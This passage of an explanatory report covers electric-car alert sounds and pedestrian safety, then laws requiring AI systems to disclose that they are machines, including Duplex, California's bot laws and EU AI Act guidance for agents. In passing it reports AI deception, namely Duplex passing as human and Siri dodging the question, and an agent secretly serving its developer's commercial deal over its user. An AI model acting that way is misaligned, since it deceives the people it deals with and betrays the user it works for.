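|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully electric | 129 | 132 | 84 | 57 | 51 | 57 | 58 |
| Hybrid | 223 | 195 | 182 | 127 | 119 | 118 | 99 |
| Petrol and diesel | 71 | 67 | 64 | 58 | 56 | 59 | 57 |

The rate for fully electric cars had already fallen to 57 by 2020, when the rule had applied for only eighteen months and only to newly introduced models. Most of the cars that had to have a sound came later, as the number of electric cars grew from 292,000 to 806,000 during 2022 and 2023. If the sound had caused the earlier fall, the rate should have kept falling as more cars had it, but it rose slightly.

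The early rates are also uncertain. The average of 137 for 2014–2018 is based on about 150 casualties, and the rate for 2014 alone was 329. Early electric cars had short ranges and covered fewer miles, so Wadud estimated their mileage from odometer readings at annual roadworthiness tests. British cars are first tested at three years old, so the readings left out the newest cars, which made up a large part of the electric fleet at the time. If he underestimated their mileage, the early rates are too high and the real fall was smaller.

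Other things changed in the same years. Electric cars spread beyond their first enthusiasts, so their drivers and the streets they used probably changed. The pandemic emptied town centres in 2020 and cut demand for taxis, which may explain much of the drop in the hybrid rate that year. The hybrid rate fell again in 2023, while the conventional rate barely changed. This could be because newer hybrids had alert sounds, or because more families bought hybrids and drove them outside city centres.

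Cars also became better at braking automatically. *New Cars Are Much Better at Sensing Pedestrians*, from the US motoring association AAA, reports that automatic braking avoided none of the night-time test collisions with a dummy pedestrian in 2019 and 60% in 2025. Electric cars are newer on average than petrol cars, so a larger share of them have such systems. Quietness could therefore still be a danger that better braking offsets, even though casualty rates are equal. Wadud suggests that this equipment may partly explain why the rates are equal.

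He found a similar pattern in how badly pedestrians were hurt. Among about 53,000 casualties from 2019 to 2022, people hit by electric cars were no more likely to be seriously or fatally injured than people hit by conventional cars, even though electric cars are heavier. For people hit by hybrids, the odds of such an injury were about 23% lower than for those hit by conventional cars.

### A comparison that would isolate the sound

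To measure the alert sound's effect, researchers would have to compare cars that are otherwise nearly identical. European rules gave manufacturers until July 2021 to add the sound to designs already on sale, so some models may have gained a speaker partway through production. Researchers could compare cars of one such model, built shortly before and after the change with the same brakes, by how many pedestrians they hit per mile in the same years and kinds of area.

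They could then separate low-speed crashes from those at higher speeds, where tyre noise makes the sound irrelevant. If the cars with speakers had fewer low-speed crashes but just as many high-speed ones, the sound would be the most likely reason. Fewer crashes at every speed would suggest that the drivers or the roads explained the difference. Wadud also recommends comparing crashes by speed, but STATS19 records the speed limit, not the car's speed. Investigators could also use recalls to compare cars whose alert failed with identical cars whose alert worked, if they could establish which was which.

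If the alert sound prevented a fifth of low-speed pedestrian casualties, a study would need about 640 such casualties, divided between cars with and without the sound, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Fully electric cars in Great Britain injured 996 pedestrians at all speeds in five years, so researchers would have to combine data from many models or several countries. In *EVs and hybrids twice as likely to hit pedestrians, study shows* (Los Angeles Times, 2024), Edwards said he planned to repeat his study with data from 2019 onward to test the sound. A larger sample will not help much unless he also separates cars with speakers from those without.

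### Blind pedestrians in the records

Neither British study separates blind pedestrians from everyone else, and there would be too few to analyse if it did. If one pedestrian casualty in 200 were blind, fully electric cars would have injured about five blind people in Britain between 2019 and 2023. If quietness had doubled the number to five, it would have raised the overall casualty rate by less than half of one per cent. Wadud's confidence interval runs from 9% below the rate for conventional cars to 8% above it, so the study could not detect a doubling of the danger to blind people.

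The records also leave out blind people who go out less because of quiet cars, and each trip they give up makes the streets look safer. Wadud's finding is good news for pedestrians in general, but it provides almost no evidence of how quiet cars affect the people who campaigned for the rule. Most of that evidence still has to come from experiments on what people can hear.

### Finding several cars at once

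The US and UN rules rest mainly on tests of how soon people notice one approaching car. In a car park, a pedestrian may need to know where two or three cars are. *Auditory localization of multiple stationary electric vehicles* (Müller, Forssén and Kropp, 2025) tested how well 52 listeners at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden could work this out by ear.

Each listener stood inside a ring of 24 loudspeakers hidden by a curtain and heard one, two or three simulated cars 7.5 metres away. They had ten seconds to point a converted toy water gun at each car and pull the trigger. The researchers used a recording of an idling petrol Volkswagen and three artificial sounds modelled on those of real electric cars. They set all four to the same perceived loudness, and each artificial sound met the minimum levels of both the UN and US rules in at least two frequency bands.

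People located a single car well with every sound. The average error was under 6 degrees, and the slowest artificial sound to locate took only 0.66 seconds longer than the engine. Three cars with the same type of sound were much harder to locate.

| Sound | Average error, three cars | Average time per car |
|---|---|---|
| Idling petrol engine | 7° | 2.0 s |
| Two narrow bands of noise, from a Tesla driving forward | 11° | 3.0 s |
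| 25 tones, from an electric Volkswagen | 12° | 3.1 s |
| Two tones, from a reversing Tesla | 27° | 4.1 s |

For a car 7.5 metres away, an error of 27 degrees amounts to about 3.5 metres, more than the width of a parking space. The averages also leave out cars that a listener missed or placed more than 90 degrees off. With the two-tone sound, 20 of the 52 listeners made one of these errors on more than half of the cars, and nobody found every car. With petrol engines, 45 listeners found every car.

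People locate a sound partly by comparing when it reaches each ear and how loud it is there. A sound spread over many frequencies gives the brain many more of these comparisons than two pure tones do. Tones also blend easily with similar tones from another car. Listeners had much less trouble when the researchers paired different types of sound, so *Human Response to Electric Vehicle Noise* (Müller, 2026) attributes the errors to similarity between the sounds rather than to general masking.

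Adding an alert sound does not necessarily make a machine easier to locate, either. *Auditory Localization and Assessment of Consequential Robot Sounds* (2025) tested this in virtual reality by adding a vehicle-style sound to a robot with a low, steady hum. Listeners located the robot slightly better with the added sound, but the improvement could have been due to chance. The experiment played all the robots at the same volume, so it did not show whether an alert would help with a robot that was otherwise too quiet to hear.

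The car experiment has limits too. The listeners were 20 to 38 years old and reported normal hearing, the simulated cars did not move, and the room had no echoes. Blind people with years of practice might do better. The results still matter for the rules. Earlier US research had found pure tones especially easy to detect, so a regulator that tests only how soon people hear a single car could favour them, even though they were the hardest sounds to locate among several cars.

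The two-tone sound was also the most annoying to people who had no need to hear it. In a second experiment, Müller had 60 people do an attention task in a mock living room while simulated electric cars drove slowly past a closed window. The noise indoors was at most 21.5 dB(A), barely louder than the room's ventilation. It did not affect their performance, but they found all three alert sounds more annoying than silence. On this evidence, replacing two-tone sounds would help both pedestrians and residents.

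These results complicate the demand for one common sound. Belgium's Vias road-safety institute wants higher minimum sound levels and more uniform sounds across brands, though it regards quietness as only a possible cause of collisions, according to newmobility.news' *Silent threat?* (2026). Most of the Perkins commenters in the US had also asked for consistency. A common sound might help people recognise an electric car, but a two-tone sound would make cars in a group harder to tell apart. People can locate petrol cars even though their engines all sound broadly alike, so a common sound with energy at many frequencies could avoid much of the problem.

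## The first calls and laws for machines to say they are not human, 2015–2023

In 2015, while US regulators were still working out how loud a quiet car should be, an AI researcher in Sydney proposed a law to stop people mistaking machines for humans. Walsh (2015), in *Turing's Red Flag*, named the proposed law partly after a British law of 1865 that required someone carrying a red flag to walk ahead of every engine on the road. Under the proposal, an autonomous system should be designed so that people are unlikely to mistake it for anything else, and it should identify itself at the start of any interaction.

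The design rule provides a continuous cue, as an alert sound does. In the following years, lawmakers wrote a few narrow rules requiring machines to announce themselves, while companies made machine voices harder to tell from human ones.

Others had already asked for something similar. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) lists existing principles for robots, including that their "machine nature should be transparent". Walsh wanted a legislature to make such a principle binding.

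### Where Walsh wanted machines to identify themselves

Walsh counted any system with some freedom to act independently as autonomous, and his first example was the self-driving car. He argued that drivers behind one in fog could leave a smaller gap because its radar can detect that the road ahead is clear. At a diversion, they could expect it to slow down while it worked out where to go. He suggested marking the cars with a special number plate or a flashing magenta light. People could recognize early self-driving cars by the large spinning sensors on their roofs, but Walsh expected this cue to disappear as the sensors shrank.

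His second example was Apple's assistant Siri, which would "neither confirm nor deny" that it was a computer when he asked. In 2015 a couple more questions would have revealed that it was, so Walsh objected mainly to the precedent. He also thought online poker players would want to know if an opponent was a program that never tired and calculated the odds exactly. Written text was the hardest case. The Associated Press already used software to write most of its US corporate earnings reports, and Walsh accepted that readers might not care who had compiled a table of share prices.

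The announcement rule also covers machines that deal with each other. Walsh wanted a bot negotiating for a car on someone's behalf to be able to tell whether the dealer was a person or another bot.

He admitted that deception might sometimes help, as in interactive fiction or, more controversially, robots that care for old people. He told critics who thought a law premature that a new technology is most dangerous before society has adjusted to it, and that society could repeal the law once AI became common. His suggestion of repeal is doubtful for phone calls, because people can safely assume a caller is human when almost every caller is, but not when half are machines.

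### What happened to the red flag

The 1865 Act required a crew of three for each road engine. One of them walked at least 60 yards ahead with a flag, warned riders and helped horses past. The Act limited engines to 4 mph, or 2 mph in towns. It also banned them from sounding their whistles, so the person on foot had to give the warning.

Critics of regulation often cite this law as a warning. Lindsey (2026), in *Historical Lessons for AI Regulation*, cites it to argue against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Parliament wrote the rules for steam engines of up to fourteen tons, but the same rules later applied to motor cars of about one ton. Commentators have long said that Britain lost its lead in making cars as a result, though Lindsey explicitly leaves that claim unproved.

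The flag can't have done much of that damage. UK Parliament's *Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878* dropped it in England before the first petrol cars, though Walsh and Lindsey both date its end to 1896. Someone still had to walk at least 20 yards ahead, which kept every vehicle to walking pace, and the old speed limits stayed.

The UK's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* ended the requirement for a person to walk ahead of vehicles under three tons and raised their speed limit to 14 mph. Each vehicle still had to carry a bell or other instrument that could give "audible and sufficient warning" of its "approach or position". Parliament had replaced a warning that held the vehicle back with one that hardly burdened its driver. This history is a good argument against signals that stop a machine from doing its job. A spoken notice at the start of a phone call is much closer to the bell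 than to the person walking ahead, unless the people who hear it hang up.

### The Duplex demonstration

In May 2018 Google demonstrated a phone system that plainly broke Walsh's design rule. Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, published recordings of it calling a hair salon and restaurants, whose staff appeared not to know they were talking to a machine. Duplex could make certain bookings and ask about opening hours, but it could not hold a general conversation. Google trained it separately for each task, and it handed calls to a human operator when it could not complete them.

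Duplex's engineers had added "hmm"s and "uh"s, which made conversations sound more natural to people in user studies. Duplex could answer a simple "hello?" in under a tenth of a second, but the engineers sometimes made it delay its reply to a complicated sentence, because an instant one would have sounded odd. Leviathan and Matias wrote that the hesitations also let the listener know the system was still processing. A soft tone could have done the same without suggesting that a person was thinking.

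The conference audience cheered, but many people were appalled. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called it "horrifying" that Google had added hesitations to deceive the person on the other end (Fortune, 2018). Google's announcement had mentioned transparency only about the purpose of the call. Within days the company said it was designing the feature "with disclosure built-in". BuzzFeed News reported in *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls* that Google did not explain how this would work.

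The Verge (2018) reported that by November Google was promising to always tell people when an AI was calling. When the caller was human, Google thought it was enough to say the call came "from Google". Google had in effect accepted that an AI should announce itself, but it kept the humanlike voice.

### California's bot law

California's governor approved a law on bots in September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) defines a bot as an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. The law applies to whoever uses the bot, including companies and government bodies, but places no duty on the service providers of online platforms.

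The law does not simply require bots to identify themselves. A user of a bot breaks it only if all of the following are true:

- The user intends to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity.
- The purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication.
- The aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

A clear and conspicuous notice that the account is a bot protects the user from liability under the law.

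The law applies only when a bot deceives people about the content of its messages, which leaves a large gap. Suppose a shop's bot calls itself Anna and describes a face cream accurately. It has misled customers about what they are talking to, but arguably not about the cream. If the bot also claims to have used the cream for years, the case against the shop becomes much stronger. Schwartz (2019) noted that the law leaves public-service bots largely unaffected, because they do not try to sell anything or win votes.

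The law would probably not have covered Duplex either. Duplex made phone calls, while the law covers accounts that appear on public websites and apps. Its calls were also truthful about their purpose, since a real customer needed a haircut. A separate California law covers some automated calls, and requires a live human voice to introduce a prerecorded message, ask for consent to play it and say if the recorded voice is artificial. But Duplex composed its replies during the call instead of playing a recording.

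The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) pointed out that intent is hard to prove. SB 1001 sets no penalty and gives victims no right to sue under it. The firm expected the state attorney general to enforce it through California's general law on unfair competition, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. According to the legal services company Epiq, legislators had removed provisions for users to report bots, for organisations to decide within 72 hours whether to act, and for the attorney general to receive the details.

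The law has no visible record of enforcement. Five years after the law took effect, *Sleeper Social Bots* (2024), which tested political bots on an invented California ballot measure, still called the route to enforcement "unclear". Enforcement is difficult partly because people who never discover that a bot deceived them do not complain, and the law does not require anyone to look for such cases.

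Few other jurisdictions passed similar laws. A federal bot disclosure bill died in the Congress of 2019–21. New Jersey passed a law that, like California's, prohibits using undisclosed bots to knowingly deceive consumers in online sales. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) describes both laws as limited. Some scholars objected that enforcing such laws could unmask people whose accounts merely looked automated. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) observes that the European Union's draft partly avoided this problem by placing the duty on the companies that provide AI systems.

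### The attempt to widen it

In 2025 California considered a replacement, AB 410. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) explains that legislators in 2018 worried mainly about sales and elections, but that generative AI had since spread humanlike bots to many other settings.

| | SB 1001 | AB 410, with the committee's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes covered | Sales and elections | Any |
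| Bots covered | Online accounts run almost entirely without a person | Accounts and apps that a reasonable person could take for human |
| Notice | Protects the user from liability | Required before any interaction |
| If someone asks | No specific rule | The bot must answer truthfully |
| Enforcement | Not specified | State and local prosecutors, with civil penalties |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that requiring every bot to disclose itself would violate the constitutional right to free speech. Some simple chatbots give answers that people wrote in advance, so a rule about those bots also regulates what those people say. The committee replied that generative AI's output has a much weaker connection to any human's message, and that courts generally accept disclosure rules more readily than other limits on speech. It admitted that the bill could still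 affect someone who had carefully trained a bot to express their own views.

The committee has the better argument in the case of a sales or booking agent, since a one-line notice doesn't restrict anything else the agent says. The objection is stronger for an anonymous political account that a person runs with heavy help from software. AB 410 did not settle the matter, since it stalled in committee in August 2025 (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 410*, 2025).

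### Counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted a much broader ban. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, Dennett (2023) points out that societies have protected money from forgery for as long as money has existed. AI now lets anyone make a fake person who can pass for real online. He wanted to outlaw both making these "counterfeit people" and passing them on, with severe penalties.

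His main concern was democracy, which depends on the informed consent of the governed. Whoever controls enough counterfeit people, he argued, can distract and confuse voters and exploit their fears until they give in. This threatens society as a whole, whereas SB 1001 deals with individual deceptions. Just as forged banknotes make shopkeepers suspicious of genuine ones, convincing machines could make even people who have never met a bot doubt each other.

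The philosopher Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called Dennett's essay alarmist. Dennett called counterfeit people the most dangerous artefacts in human history, which is hard to defend given nuclear weapons. But the case for disclosure doesn't depend on that claim. An AI caller that discloses that it is an AI isn't passing for a person, so a ban on counterfeit people would still allow useful agents.

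The comparison with money also points to a weakness in relying on notices. Central banks make genuine notes hard to copy because they can't expect forgers to label their fakes. The equivalent would be a way for people to prove that they are human, or that a human wrote a message. *AI Deception* (2023) calls for "bot-or-not laws" under which chatbots would introduce themselves as AIs and AI-made images would carry a mark such as a thick red border. Because malicious users could remove these marks, it also suggests digital signatures to verify human-made material.

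### Making the voice itself a signal

People can no longer count on recognizing a machine unaided. The California committee cited a 2024 study in which most of about 1,000 participants could not tell a bot's social media posts from a person's. In 2025, the committee described the latest voice bots as close to human quality.

In January 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed a way to put the lost cue back. Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, want companies to run every AI voice through a ring modulator, the device that gave the Daleks in the television series *Doctor Who* their harsh voices. It multiplies the voice by a low, steady tone. If one component of the voice has frequency $f$ and the tone has frequency $m$, the result is

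$$\sin(2\pi ft)\,\sin(2\pi mt)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos 2\pi(f-m)t-\cos 2\pi(f+m)t\right].$$

A component at 200 Hz and a tone at 30 Hz therefore produce new components at 170 and 230 Hz. In a sung or spoken vowel, the frequencies are close to whole-number multiples of a single pitch, such as 200, 400 and 600 Hz. The new frequencies fall between these multiples, which makes the voice sound metallic. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a tone between 30 and 80 Hz and a strength of at least 20%, which they say leaves the words easy to understand. The new frequencies lie close to the original ones, so an ordinary phone line should carry most of the effect.

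This is Walsh's design rule applied to speech. An opening announcement doesn't help someone who joins the call late, wasn't listening at the start or doesn't understand the language. A robotic voice would reach all of these people, and Schneier and Raghavan want it to work even in a one-second clip. They expect the public to learn the signal quickly because films and television have used it for decades. That is plausible, but they offer sample recordings and no listening tests. The carmakers' experience suggests testing the voice first, since few people recognized General Motors' artificial car sound as a car when they heard it by itself.

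They concede that scammers will not comply. Their plan relies on the large companies whose software produces most AI voices to apply the effect before customers receive the audio. But some customers have lost the ability to speak and use a synthetic voice instead. A modulator on every voice would lead listeners to mistake these callers for machines. Exempting them would require companies to check who is using the unmodified voice, because scammers would want it too.

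## What the law now requires of AI agents that deal with other people, 2024–2026

Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI agents in the European Union have had to build them so that people know when they are dealing with an AI. This duty comes from Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It protects anyone an agent deals with directly, including a restaurant worker who answers its call. California has also passed disclosure laws, but they mostly protect people who use a chatbot or buy from the company that runs it.

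Article 50(1) places the duty on providers, so it applies even when a private diner uses an agent to phone a restaurant. The duty also covers open-source systems, systems that were on the market before August 2026, and providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. It does not help Dave Strauss, because his restaurant is in Britain.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) contains guidelines on how to apply the article. The Commission approved the text on 20 July, thirteen days before the duty took effect. It explained in a covering note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), that the guidelines would apply only after translation and formal adoption. At first, therefore, companies had a binding duty but only provisional guidance on how to meet it. By 5 November the Commission's web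 page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), described the guidelines as adopted and offered them in 23 languages. Even after adoption they are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

### When the duty applies

A system falls under Article 50(1) if it meets four conditions.

1. It is an AI system. An ordinary out-of-office reply does not count.
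2. Its provider intends it to interact with people. Information or actions must be able to pass both ways, though one message and one reply are enough, and the AI may start the exchange. A spam filter or a face-recognition gate does not interact in this sense.
3. The interaction is direct. When a customer service worker uses an AI tool to help her write to a customer, the customer is dealing with the worker.
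4. The other party is a human being. The duty does not cover calls between programs whose output nobody intends a person to see.

Companies could easily abuse the third condition by putting one employee nominally in charge of a thousand AI conversations and claiming that customers were dealing with her. The Commission says the mere possibility that a human could step in does not remove the duty. The exception applies only if the employee has properly reviewed the AI's text and sent it as the customer's main correspondent. A service that mixes human and AI replies must disclose which ones come from the AI.

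### What an agent must disclose

Paragraph 31 of the guidelines covers agents that can interact with the people instructing them, or with anyone else while carrying out a task such as making a booking, handling correspondence, negotiating a contract or buying something. Providers must design these agents to disclose both their artificial nature and "the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission justifies the second disclosure by saying that people need to know who authorised the agent and who is accountable for what it does.

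The provider of a general-purpose agent often cannot know whether the agent will deal with people other than its user. One customer may use it only to sort files, while another may have it phone plumbers. In such cases, the Commission wants the provider to build the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The provider therefore cannot justify leaving out disclosure by saying that it never expected the agent to talk to anyone.

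Agents must also identify themselves to their own users at every new interaction and at key steps such as asking for authorisation or reporting results. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says in *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) that the final guidelines include specific wording on agents.

It is not always clear whom an agent is acting for. Stocker and Lehr describe "shadow principals", meaning developers, platforms or advertisers whose aims an agent may serve alongside its user's. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for an item at under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. If the agent tells both sellers only the user's name, the cheaper seller will not find out why it lost the sale.

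### What counts as telling someone

The Act does not prescribe a form of words. On the phone, the Commission expects a spoken statement at the beginning of the call. An email from an agent can carry a label at the top. The Commission lists several kinds of notice that are insufficient by themselves:

- a line in the terms and conditions, a web address or the product's documentation
- a watermark or other marking that only a machine can read
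- an ambiguous word such as "assistant", or a humanlike persona that may mislead people
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a purely technical description such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind most chatbots)

A distinctive tone can help people recognise an AI, but it is not enough by itself. The robotic voice that Schneier and Raghavan proposed would probably also need a spoken notice, unless it left almost no doubt that the caller was a machine.

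In most cases, one prominent notice before the first interaction is enough. The Commission counts the first interaction separately for each person, so if a waiter hands the phone to the manager, the agent has to notify the manager too. This helps people who join a call late, though the agent must be able to detect a new person on the line.

The Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier situations, such as dealings with children, elderly people and people with disabilities, conversations with someone in emotional distress, and long relationships with AI companions. Advice on money, insurance, law or health and the handling of complaints also call for reminders, because people are more likely to be misled there. In any setting, an agent must disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused about it. The Commission also warns against using too many notices,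 since people stop noticing banners they see everywhere.

### When an agent may stay silent

Under the obviousness exception, a provider does not have to give notice if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would plainly see that they are dealing with AI. The phrase comes from EU consumer law, where it describes the average consumer. To rely on the exception, a provider must first work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target audience, and then show that the average member of that group would plainly see that it is AI.

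The Commission limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". A code-review tool available only to professional developers qualifies, and so does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game where players plainly cannot be meeting another human. A helpdesk chatbot does not qualify if people might mistake its answers for a human's, and a lifelike robotic pet does not qualify either. The provider cannot use the exception if the system is open to the general public and that public includes children or disabled people to whom the AI would be less obvious. An agent that phones shops and restaurants will therefore hardly ever qualify, because the provider cannot control who answers.

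The Commission adds that people may know that chatbots exist without realising that they are talking to one. On this reading, AI becoming more realistic is a reason to apply the exception more narrowly. Walsh's idea of repealing disclosure laws once AI became common does not fit this reading.

Systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes are also exempt. An AI undercover agent could pose as a human online, for example. The exemption covers other public authorities as well as the police, but the authorising law must specify the purpose and protect third parties' rights. The exemption does not cover hotlines and chatbots that the public uses to report crimes. A system that the police use for both undercover work and ordinary enquiries must identify itself when answering the ordinary enquiries.

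Researchers testing whether people can tell a spoken AI from a human do not have to disclose which is which, as long as the system exists only for research. For companies, the Act exempts testing before a product goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions, so the disclosure duty still applies if a company's agent calls real restaurants as a trial.

### One agent, three tasks

Suppose a café owner in Lyon asks an agent to phone a restaurant to book a staff dinner, email a coffee supplier to ask for a lower price, and get a delivery quote from a courier company's software.

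The phone call meets all four conditions. The agent should begin with something like "This is an AI system calling for Café Lumière." Calling itself the café's assistant would not be enough, because assistants are often human. Strauss's caller said it was an AI only when he asked, which would have been too late in the EU.

Whether the email needs a notice depends on who sends it. If the owner reads the agent's draft, corrects it and sends it herself, the supplier is dealing with her and needs no notice. If the agent sends the email and the owner only had a chance to stop it, the email should carry a notice that it comes from an AI acting for the café. The agent need not repeat the notice in later emails to the supplier's sales manager, but it should give one to any colleague who joins the exchange.

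The request to the courier's software needs no notice if a program answers it and nobody at the courier company is meant to see it. It does need one if the software passes an unusual question to a dispatcher, who types a reply. The agent may not be able to tell that a person has joined in, so a cautious provider would have it identify itself as an AI in every free-text message. This does almost no harm when the reader is a program.

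If the agent instead books the dinner through an online form, the restaurant's staff see a new reservation but exchange no messages with the agent, so Article 50(1) probably requires no notice. The same would be true if large numbers of agents booked tables there, as they did at restaurants on Resy.

### Where the guidelines go further than the Act

Article 50(1) requires that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, but it does not mention the principal. Of all the additions in the guidelines, the requirement to name the principal therefore goes furthest beyond the article, and it is the one a company could most easily challenge in court. The Commission's own summary of the article, in a table near the start of the guidelines, also omits the principal.

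The Commission's additions on reminders and truthful answers have more support. The Act requires only a clear notice no later than the first interaction, but the article is meant to let people decide how far to trust what they hear. An agent that announced itself at the start and later denied being an AI would defeat that purpose. It is harder to defend the Commission's refusal to let providers argue that the AI is obvious when vulnerable people may be listening. The Act asks whether it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, and a court might think the Commission has applied the test to the least observant person instead.

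Requiring an agent to name its principal also prevents anonymous enquiries. Someone may want an agent to ask a clinic about a test, or a landlord about a flat, without giving a name. A human caller can do this, but paragraph 31 makes no exception for agents making such enquiries. A court that kept the requirement might let the agent say only that it was calling for a private individual, at least until the call led to a booking or a contract.

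National authorities will probably still start from the guidelines, since the Commission wrote them partly for those authorities. A provider that breaches Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower figure, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. Anyone with grounds to think that a provider has broken the rule, including a restaurateur who has no contract with the provider, may complain to the authorities.

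### California protects customers and users

On 28 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1609, a law on customer service chatbots that takes effect in January 2027 (full text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609*, 2026). Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not present a customer service chatbot as human, and they must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. They must give the notice in the medium the chatbot uses, so a chatbot on the phone has to speak it.

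Disclosure is only part of the law. A business must also make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a human within 15 minutes of a request, or to offer an appointment within one business day. When he signed it, Newsom spoke of "less time running in circles with customer service chatbots", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). The law goes further than the EU rule in one respect, because a customer who learns that she is talking to a machine can also insist on a person.

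CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows that the bill at first covered every operator of a customer service chatbot available in California, and would have required large online businesses to provide a human within five minutes. Legislators later limited the whole law to large businesses and exempted credit reporting agencies, hospitals' communications about care and billing, and phone or chat lines reserved for dealings between businesses.

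Public prosecutors enforce the law, and customers cannot sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the law does not define what counts as one violation. If every undisclosed conversation counted, a thousand of them could cost a company nearly $10 million. If a badly designed chatbot counted as one violation, the company would pay at most $5,000.

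AB 1609 gives third parties almost no protection. It would not cover a diner's agent phoning a restaurant, because the diner is not a large business and the agent is not providing customer service. It also would not cover a supermarket chain's agent bargaining with a farmer, because the farmer is the chain's supplier, not its customer. The law may protect a few third parties, because its disclosure clause covers any "reasonable person interacting with" the chatbot, while other parts of the law refer to customers. If a delivery company's chatbot phoned a customer's neighbour about a parcel, the neighbour might have a right to the notice.

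SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it human. This notice rule is close to the one in AB 1609. SB 243's rule protects the person talking to the chatbot, who nearly always chose to use it.

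The Californian and European tests would give different results for an AI that fools only some people. Suppose a customer service line uses a slightly flat voice, and seven callers in ten realise that it is an AI. In the EU the provider has to give notice, because plenty of doubt remains. In California the business could argue that a reasonable person is unlikely to be misled. That argument would become easier as more companies answered their phones with AI, because callers would come to expect a machine. Once nearly every large company did so, a business could claim that its voice no longer misled anyone, and the duty to give notice might lapse at about the time callers began to mistake human staff for machines.

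California came closest to a rule for third parties with AB 410, a bill that stalled. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have required a bot to identify itself to "any person with whom it interacts". SB 1001, the narrower law it would have replaced, remains in force.

### Other jurisdictions

Most other disclosure laws also protect consumers or users. Utah's 2024 law, narrowed in 2025, requires businesses to disclose generative AI in consumer transactions mainly when the consumer clearly asks. Licensed professionals must disclose it without being asked in some high-risk dealings. Maine's 2025 law bars businesses from letting a chatbot mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they give clear notice. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative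 AI, though the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

China's labelling rules require many kinds of AI-generated text, sound and images to carry a label that people can perceive. People who never chose to use the system may therefore encounter the label, but the rules mainly target content that circulates online and do not require an agent to name its principal.

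| Law | In force | Whom it mainly protects | Would it cover a diner's agent phoning a restaurant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | August 2026 | Anyone the AI deals with directly | Yes |
| California, AB 1609 | January 2027 | Customers of large businesses | No |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Users of companion chatbots | No |
| Utah | May 2024 | Consumers, mostly when they ask | No |
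| Maine | September 2025 | Consumers | No |
| South Korea | January 2026 | Users | Probably not |
| China, labelling rules | September 2025 | People who see or hear AI-generated content | Unclear |

The pattern probably reflects where the laws came from. Most of them extend consumer protection, which assumes that a business has information the customer needs. When a diner uses an agent to contact a restaurant, the restaurant is the one that doesn't know a machine is involved.

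### Human agents may keep their principal secret

Human representatives have long had more freedom than the Commission now allows AI agents. If a company wants to buy neighbouring plots of land and fears that the owners will raise their prices if they learn who is buying, it can send someone to buy the plots in his own name. Under the common law of agency, the judge-made law on representatives in the United States, Britain and elsewhere, the company is an undisclosed principal, and the contracts are generally valid.

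The law holds both the representative and the company liable when the company's role is kept secret. Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025), a teaching text, explains that a representative who names his principal, the party he acts for, is usually not bound by the contract himself. If he keeps the principal's existence secret, he is liable on the contract, because the seller thought she was dealing with him. Rasmusen (2004) adds that the contract also binds the hidden principal, and defends this on the ground that the principal is often the one who could most easily have prevented a bad deal.

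Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US law, an undisclosed principal also may not rely on secret instructions limiting the agent's authority if a third party who knew about the principal would not reasonably have expected those limits. The seller may not know who is behind the deal, but she can sue the agent, a person she chose to trust.

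An AI agent removes that protection, because it has no money and can't be sued. If an agent reserves a table for eight without naming anyone and nobody turns up, the restaurant has no one to hold liable. Riedl and Desai point out that ordinary online shopping mostly avoids the problem, because the seller's software requires a payment card or an account before it accepts an order. The problem arises when an agent makes a promise before giving payment details. They cite bots that book restaurant tables to resell them, which leave the restaurant with an empty table if no buyer appears.

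They propose that developers treat disclosure as part of honesty when they train AI agents, so that an agent reveals that it is an AI and whom it represents. The Commission asked for the same two disclosures about a year later. With this information, a restaurant could turn away resellers and still accept an agent that really was booking for a regular customer.

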